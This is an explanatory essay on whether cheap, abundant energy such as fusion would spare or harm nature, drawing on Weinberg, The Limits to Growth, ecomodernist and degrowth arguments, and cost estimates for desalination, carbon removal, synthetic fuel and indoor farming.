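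Weinberg thought everything depended on an inexhaustible source of energy, but he did not think it had to be fusion. According to estimates he took from the geochemists Harrison Brown and Leon Silver, the uranium and thorium in ordinary granite could yield several hundred times more energy in breeder reactors than it takes to mine the rock. He warned that fusion research should not distract from building breeder reactors.

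In 1970 Weinberg and his colleague Philip Hammond raised the numbers to 20 billion people using 20 kW each, or 400 TW. According to *Climate and Energy Assessment of SPS and Alternatives*, a study of solar power satellites, 20 kW was double American use per person at the time. The study predicted that scarcer resources would require substitutes that take a lot of energy. In *Global Effects of Increased Use of Energy* (1972), Hammond and Weinberg thought worldwide weather disruption very unlikely if power stations spread their heat widely over land or sea. By current estimates, 400 TW of heat would warm the planet by about 0.6°C.

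Goeller and Weinberg (1978) concluded in *The Age of Substitutability*, first published in *Science* in 1976, that with enough energy, people could live on nearly inexhaustible materials with little loss of comfort. They would build mostly with glass, plastic, wood, cement, iron, aluminium and magnesium. Goeller and Weinberg estimated that making aluminium from clay instead of the usual ore would take only about 30% more energy. The few exceptions included phosphorus and some trace elements that crops need. Plants cannot grow without phosphorus, though energy can help to extract it from poor rock.

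The Breakthrough Institute's *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015), written by eighteen scholars and campaigners, turned Weinberg's argument about scarcity into one about conservation. It argues that people should live in cities, farm intensively and use compact sources of power, so that forests and grasslands can recover. With cheap energy, poor households could stop burning wood, farmers could grow more on each hectare, and towns could desalinate seawater instead of draining rivers. The manifesto names fusion, advanced fission and better solar panels as the most plausible long-run energy sources.

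Fusion plants would take up little space, but that alone would spare little land. Solar farms generating 8 TW would cover about 0.5% of the world's land, whereas crops, pasture and managed forests take up about half of all ice-free land. Abundant energy would spare nature on a large scale only if it changed how people farm.

### What the substitutes would cost

The table gives rough figures for four substitutes. It prices electricity at $60 per MWh, the industry's most hopeful figure for fusion.

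| What energy would do | Electricity needed | World total (TWh a year) | Compared with 2025 electricity use | Cost of the electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desalinate as much fresh water as people now withdraw | 3 kWh per cubic metre | 12,000 | 42% | 18 cents per cubic metre |
| Remove 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air | 2,000 kWh per tonne | 20,000 | 70% | $120 per tonne |
| Replace all oil with synthetic fuel | 20 kWh per litre | 120,000 | 4 times | $1.20 per litre |
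| Grow all cereals indoors | 100 kWh per kg | 300,000 | 10 times | $6 per kg |

The water and carbon removal together would take 32,000 TWh, the output of about 9,000 fusion plants of the size Ward and colleagues describe. That is most of the fleet they imagine for 2080, which would leave only a minority of the plants to replace coal.

People withdraw about 4 trillion cubic metres of fresh water a year. Desalination takes 3 kWh per cubic metre, which better technology could reduce, but not below Weinberg's theoretical minimum of about 0.75 kWh. Wilson (2025), in *Sea Water Desalination and Minerals*, puts the full cost of desalinated water at 30 to 40 cents per cubic metre in Israel and Saudi Arabia but $2.76 at the Carlsbad plant near San Diego, a difference far too large for electricity prices to explain.

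Cities can afford 40 cents a cubic metre, but agriculture uses about 70% of the water. A tonne of irrigated wheat takes roughly 1,000 cubic metres, which would cost $300 to $400 at the Israeli and Saudi prices, more than the wheat usually sells for. If electricity is a third to a half of the cost, the water would still cost $150 to $270 with free power. Farms on high ground would also have to pump the water uphill, which takes at least another 2.7 kWh per cubic metre for a rise of 1,000 metres.

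Desalination plants also discharge salty brine, which can harm sea life. Wilson suggests extracting minerals from it, and reports that Saudi Arabia hopes to turn a cost of about $1 billion a year into revenue of $10 billion to $35 billion. Magnesium gives the best return, but earning even $10 billion from it at recent prices would mean selling more than three times the world's current annual production of the metal, which would drive the price down.

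Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air takes about 2,000 kWh of heat and electricity with present designs. The theoretical minimum is less than a tenth of that, which leaves more room for improvement than in desalination. While coal plants are still running, using the same energy to replace coal power would prevent about two tonnes of emissions, so removal makes sense mainly once the grid is clean. At $60 per MWh, the energy to remove 10 billion tonnes a year would cost about $1.2 trillion, roughly 1% of world output, and the equipment would add to that.

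A litre of jet fuel holds about 10 kWh, and making it from carbon dioxide and water wastes about half of the electricity used. The electricity alone would cost $1.20 a litre, about twice the price of ordinary jet fuel in a normal year. Airlines might still need synthetic fuel because batteries are too heavy for long flights, but drivers would do much better with electric cars.

**Food.** A kilogram of wheat holds about 4 kWh of food energy. Lamps and plants together could turn perhaps 4% of the electricity into grain, which is close to their limit, so indoor wheat would need about 100 kWh per kilogram. That electricity costs $6 at $60 per MWh, while field wheat sells for about 25 cents. Electricity would have to cost about $2.50 per MWh to match that price, even if the building were free. Growers can already make money on indoor lettuce and herbs because these crops are mostly water and sell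 at a high price, but the crops take up very little of the world's farmland.

**Ores.** Average rock contains about 60 grams of copper per tonne, so a tonne of copper would require some 17,000 tonnes of rock even if none of the metal were lost. Brown and Silver estimated that treating granite would take 19 to 37 kWh per tonne. At that rate, the electricity for a tonne of copper would cost $19,000 to $37,000, well above recent copper prices. Supplying the world's copper this way would require processing nearly 400 billion tonnes of rock a year, about four times the mass of all the materials people now extract. Goeller and Weinberg would use aluminium instead, because it makes up about 8% of ordinary rock.

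The geologist Thomas Lovering doubted that cheap energy would help much in mining poor ores. In a passage quoted in the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972), he argued that it "would little reduce the total costs" of mining, which are mostly capital and labour. He also thought engineers had greatly underestimated the difficulty of disposing of the waste rock.

Cheap energy would probably discourage aluminium recycling, although the ecomodernists expect it to help people recycle metal instead of mining it. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 MWh of electricity, and remelting scrap takes about 5% as much energy. Recycling therefore saves about $800 a tonne in energy when power costs $60 per MWh, but less than $270 at $20, which removes much of the reason to collect cans. Cheap energy would help more with mixed waste, where the energy needed for separation is the obstacle.

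### A model run with unlimited resources

The Club of Rome, an international group of business people, officials and scientists, commissioned *The Limits to Growth* from a team at MIT led by Donella and Dennis Meadows. Their computer model, World3, simulated the world's population, industry, food, resources and pollution to 2100. In most runs, population and output grew, overshot what the planet could support, and collapsed.

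The team used one run to test the idea that nuclear energy would solve the resource problem. They assumed that cheap energy would let people mine poorer ores and the seabed, so they doubled the stock of resources. They also cut the new material needed for each unit of industrial output to a quarter from 1975. They thought both assumptions were too optimistic. They assumed that nuclear power would not change the average pollution per unit of output.

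Resource shortages disappeared, but the collapse still came. Industry, food and services rose slightly higher than before, pollution rose with them, and the population then fell more suddenly than in the run with doubled resources alone.

The Meadows team added other remedies one after another:

- Cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter avoided the pollution crisis, but food then ran short.
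- Doubling crop yields as well let industry grow until it produced four times as much, and pollution stopped growth again.
- Perfect voluntary birth control, without the higher yields, delayed the food crisis by about 20 years.
- With all of these together, growth still ended before 2100 as soil eroded, resources ran low and pollution rose.

The result depends on treating each remedy as a one-time improvement while growth continues. If industrial output grows by 3.5% a year, it quadruples in 40 years, so a fourfold cut in pollution per unit of output offsets 40 years of growth. If pollution per unit instead fell by 3.5% every year, total pollution would never rise. Researchers at the University of Sussex made this objection in *Models of Doom* (1973) and found that steady technical progress could put off the collapse indefinitely.

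The Meadows team had anticipated this argument and replied that each further cut in pollution is harder than the last. In one American city, they noted, cutting sulphur dioxide by 42% and soot by 66% would cost $7.5 million, but cutting them by 48% and 69% would cost $26 million. They concluded that cutting all pollution by more than three-quarters was probably unrealistic. They were much too pessimistic about sulphur dioxide. American emissions have fallen by more than 90% since 1970, while the economy has more than quadrupled. Power companies found cheaper methods, such as burning low-sulphur coal and later gas, which the 1972 cost figures could not reflect.

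*Limits to the Growth Debate*, an article in Resources for the Future's magazine *Resources*, cited the economist Simon Kuznets to make the more general point that the inventions behind major economic changes are unforeseeable by definition. That is a fair criticism of any model that projects more than a century ahead, but unforeseeable inventions can also do harm, as the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer did.

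Other critics focused on resources. The mineral economist John Tilton, in the Colorado School of Mines' *John Tilton Distinguished Lecture* (2019), objects to treating minerals like a cheese that mice eat until it is gone, because metals can be recycled after use and people can switch from one energy mineral to another. His objection does not apply to the nuclear run, in which resources lasted and pollution ended growth.

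Historical data do not yet show which run fits best. An essay published by Resilience, an American website, argues that the world closely follows the standard run, in which resources run short. Gaya Herrington compared the runs with data in 2021 and found a closer fit to the run with doubled resources, which ends in a pollution crisis. This is a weak test because the runs' curves hardly separate until about now. But abundant energy would help much more with a resource shortage than with a pollution crisis, though it would also help with pollution if the main pollutant were carbon dioxide, which fusion plants do not emit. World3 could not show this because it has no separate energy supply. It also has no prices.

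### Warnings against cheap energy

Amory Lovins, who became the British representative of the environmental group Friends of the Earth in 1971, argued in *Thermal Limits to World Energy-Use* (1973) that waste heat could disturb the climate within about a century if energy use kept growing by 5% a year. He therefore called plans to solve resource problems with nuclear energy "premature". In a 1977 interview he raised an objection that did not depend on heat, saying that discovering clean, cheap and abundant energy would be close to a disaster because of what people would do with it.

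In March 1989, two chemists in Utah, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, announced that they had achieved fusion at room temperature on a laboratory bench. Before it became clear that other laboratories could not reproduce the result, reporters asked prominent environmentalists how they felt about unlimited energy, and the Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Fusion* (1989) collected their answers.

Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*, compared cheap, abundant energy to "giving a machine gun to an idiot child". The activist Jeremy Rifkin called it "the worst thing that could happen to our planet". Critics of environmentalism still quote both remarks, usually without Ehrlich's qualification that he did not object to cheap, clean power in itself and thought it could be a great boon. He objected to how industrial societies had used the power they already had.

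The physicist John Holdren made the most specific argument, that clean fuel would not change a "pave the planet and paint it green" attitude to nature. The newspaper added that a hydrogen-powered bulldozer can still knock down trees. Holdren did not oppose fusion, and in 1995 he chaired a White House panel that recommended continuing American fusion research.

Some of the supporting claims were wrong or no longer hold. Rifkin cited a study which found that 88% of oil and gas reserves would be gone by 2025, but the world used more of both that year than ever before. He also said that 800 million people went to bed hungry, more than at any time in history. The number today is somewhat lower, although the world has three billion more people and uses far more energy. The anthropologist Laura Nader claimed that quality of life declined on every indicator between 1950 and 1970 while energy use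 doubled, but average American life expectancy rose by more than two years over that period.

The physicist Albert Bartlett responded to the same news in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1989). One colleague had told the press that unlimited fusion would be "incredibly beneficial", and another that it would be among the greatest disasters ever. Bartlett thought the pessimist was probably right. He expected leaders to drop every idea of limits, and people to adapt to the damage instead of preventing it, as city dwellers had adapted to smog.

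Gardner makes a similar case today in *Fusion Energy*, written for an organisation that campaigns for a steady-state economy, in which the flow of materials and energy stays within ecological limits. He argues that fusion in a growth-driven economy would be "a wholesale disaster". His example of a better path is Gaviotas, a village in Colombia that runs on renewable energy and harvests resin from its trees instead of felling them, although logging would pay more. He concedes that a community of a few hundred people is hardly a model for large cities, which will probably need powerful energy sources indefinitely.

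Degrowth writers go further and want rich countries to deliberately use less energy and fewer materials. The anthropologist Jason Hickel argued in 2016 that an economy run entirely on clean energy would do the same things it does now with fossil fuels, such as clearing forests, expanding meat farms and filling landfills. Kallis and Bliss, in *Post-environmentalism*, trace ecomodernism to a circle in the San Francisco Bay Area in the mid-2000s that believed American environmentalism had failed.

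The critics argue that cheap power lowers the cost of digging, pumping and building, so projects that used to lose money become profitable. Suppose a copper mine spends $15 on each tonne of rock, including $3 on energy, and copper sells for $10,000 a tonne. Rock is then worth mining if it contains more than 0.15% copper. If energy were free, the threshold would fall to 0.12%. The company would mine more rock and leave more waste for each tonne of metal, though the change is modest because labour and machinery cost much more than energy.

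Land could be more vulnerable. The ecomodernists explain that mountains, deserts and boreal forests have mostly survived because nobody has found an economic use for them. Cheap energy might create one, for example by bringing desalinated water to desert resorts and new cities. Iceland's highlands had little economic use until the government wanted power for a smelter and flooded part of them. This is the weakest point in the ecomodernist case, because land protected only by its lack of use loses that protection once someone finds a use for it.

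### Does use outrun substitution?

Part of the dispute is about facts. Bartlett pointed out that a 5% cut in pollution per kilometre is worth nothing if people drive 5% further. In general, if consumption rises by a fraction g, total damage falls only if damage per unit of consumption falls by more than

g ÷ (1 + g).

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the growth formula implies that halving the price of all energy would raise incomes by about 5%, and that free energy would raise them by 18%. To keep total damage to nature steady, damage per unit of income would then have to fall by about 5% in the first case and 15% in the second. If cheap energy made the world ten times richer, damage per unit would have to fall by 90%.

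The fear of abundant energy therefore depends on the same assumption as the greatest hopes for it, that it would transform the economy. At the prices most studies expect from fusion, neither would come true, and fusion would affect nature mainly by replacing some fossil fuel. However, average damage per dollar could understate the harm, because an 18% rise in income might go mostly into flights, larger houses and aluminium, which do more damage per dollar than haircuts or software. Evidence on rebound effects also suggests that when energy services become cheaper, people use more of them, which offsets much of the potential saving.

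The record depends on the kind of damage:

- **Air pollution.** American emissions of the six most common air pollutants have fallen by nearly 80% since 1970, even though Americans drive about three times as far. Bartlett's own example went the other way.
- **Farmland.** The ecomodernists report that the land needed to feed the average person halved in the fifty years from the mid-1960s. But population more than doubled in that time, so the total did not fall.
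- **Materials.** The world extracts about three times as much material as in 1970, according to the United Nations Environment Programme. Output grew faster, so this is only relative decoupling.
- **Carbon dioxide.** Emissions from energy have more than doubled since 1970.

Forests have recovered in some places. *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* notes that trees cover about 80% of New England, up from about 50% at the end of the nineteenth century. This happened partly because farming moved to the Midwest, and some of the damage to nature moved with it.

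Robert Ayres's work on useful energy implies that energy matters more to growth than most economists believe, but he rejects unlimited substitution. Ayres (2005) argues in *On the Practical Limits of Substitution* that both extremes in this debate conflict with the facts and in some respects with the laws of physics. The cost figures above support him. Energy can replace rivers as a source of drinking water, but replacing sunlit fields with lamps would take ten times the world's electricity.

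### Is more consumption good?

People who agreed on these facts could still disagree about whether they want a richer, more energy-intensive world. In the Los Angeles Times' *High-Energy Dispute*, a reader replying to Rifkin accused environmentalists of sacrificing human life "for the sake of fish, trees and inanimate nature". The ecomodernists also put human needs first when these conflict with protecting nature. They accept that a new coal plant in Bangladesh would pollute the air but say it would also save lives. Yet they value wild places for spiritual and aesthetic reasons, and say people could prosper on a planet with much less wildlife but should not want to.

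Some critics would object to abundant energy even if it did not damage nature. The social critic Ivan Illich argued in *Energy and Equity* (1974) that heavy energy use makes people dependent and unequal even when the power is clean. Giorgos Kallis has argued that societies should choose limits whether or not nature imposes them. Neither argument depends on energy being scarce, so the success of fusion power would not refute them.

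*The Limits to Growth* argued that people could live well with a constant population and a constant stock of machinery and buildings. It quoted John Stuart Mill, who wrote in the nineteenth century that culture and morals could go on improving after an economy stopped growing. It also quoted Bertrand Russell's example of a pin factory whose workers learn to make twice as many pins in the same time. Russell thought a sensible society would halve their hours, but that real employers would keep half the workers at full hours and dismiss the rest. By the same reasoning, people could take the gains from cheap energy as leisure rather than more goods.

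In 2022, Rob Jackson and colleagues at Stanford compared 140 countries and found that measures such as life expectancy, infant survival and happiness improve little above about 2.4 kW per person, close to today's world average. Low-demand scenarios suggest that decent living could take much less. But the comparison uses averages for countries as they are now, and infant survival cannot improve much once nearly every child lives. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what people might do with energy far cheaper than any country has had. It does suggest that extra energy matters most to people who have little, and most degrowth writers and ecomodernists agree on that.

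### Population, pollution charges and protected land

Several early arguments assumed that more energy would mean many more people. Weinberg called the human urge to multiply "limitless", and in 1989 some environmentalists feared that fusion would overcrowd the Earth. The Los Angeles Times listed a population explosion among fusion's possible drawbacks and a stable population among its benefits.

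The benefit now looks much more likely. Birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer, and the United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion, about half the 20 billion that Weinberg and Hammond considered. Cheap energy could bring the peak forward if it helped poor countries develop, although schooling for girls and access to contraception probably matter more.

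Cheap energy makes it cheaper to clean up pollution, but that won't reduce pollution if polluting is free. Suppose a factory could capture its waste gas for $150 a tonne, including $60 for electricity. If the government charged $100 for each tonne released, the factory would pay the charge and pollute. If electricity were free, capture would cost $90 a tonne, and the factory would capture the gas instead. Without the charge, it would pollute however cheap electricity was. The same applies to removing carbon dioxide from the air, because nobody can sell the cleaner air to the people who breathe it.

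Both sides accept some version of this point. Gardner wants taxes on pollution and resource depletion, and tariffs to protect countries that adopt those taxes. The Meadows team mentioned including the costs of pollution and depletion in the price of each product, or making every factory on a river draw its water downstream of its own waste pipe. American air became cleaner mainly because laws required it, and cheap substitutes made those laws easier to obey.

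Land needs a different remedy, since taxing a company for clearing a forest does not bring the forest back. About 17% of the world's land has formal protection, and governments agreed in 2022 to aim for 30% by 2030. Where protection is effective, cheap energy would push farmers to grow more on their existing fields, with more fertiliser and irrigation. Elsewhere, cheap inputs could make it profitable to plough new fields. Which effect is larger depends partly on demand. Demand for bread is limited, so higher wheat yields tend to save land, but a region that exports beef or palm oil can sell nearly all it produces and may clear more forest as its yields rise.

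Gardner wants governments to protect habitats, and the ecomodernists say that "there must still be a conservation politics" because technology alone will not bring back wild nature. They disagree about whether economies should keep growing outside the protected land. Governments could protect much more land before any fusion plant exists, but the farmers and loggers who now use it would need other ways to earn a living.
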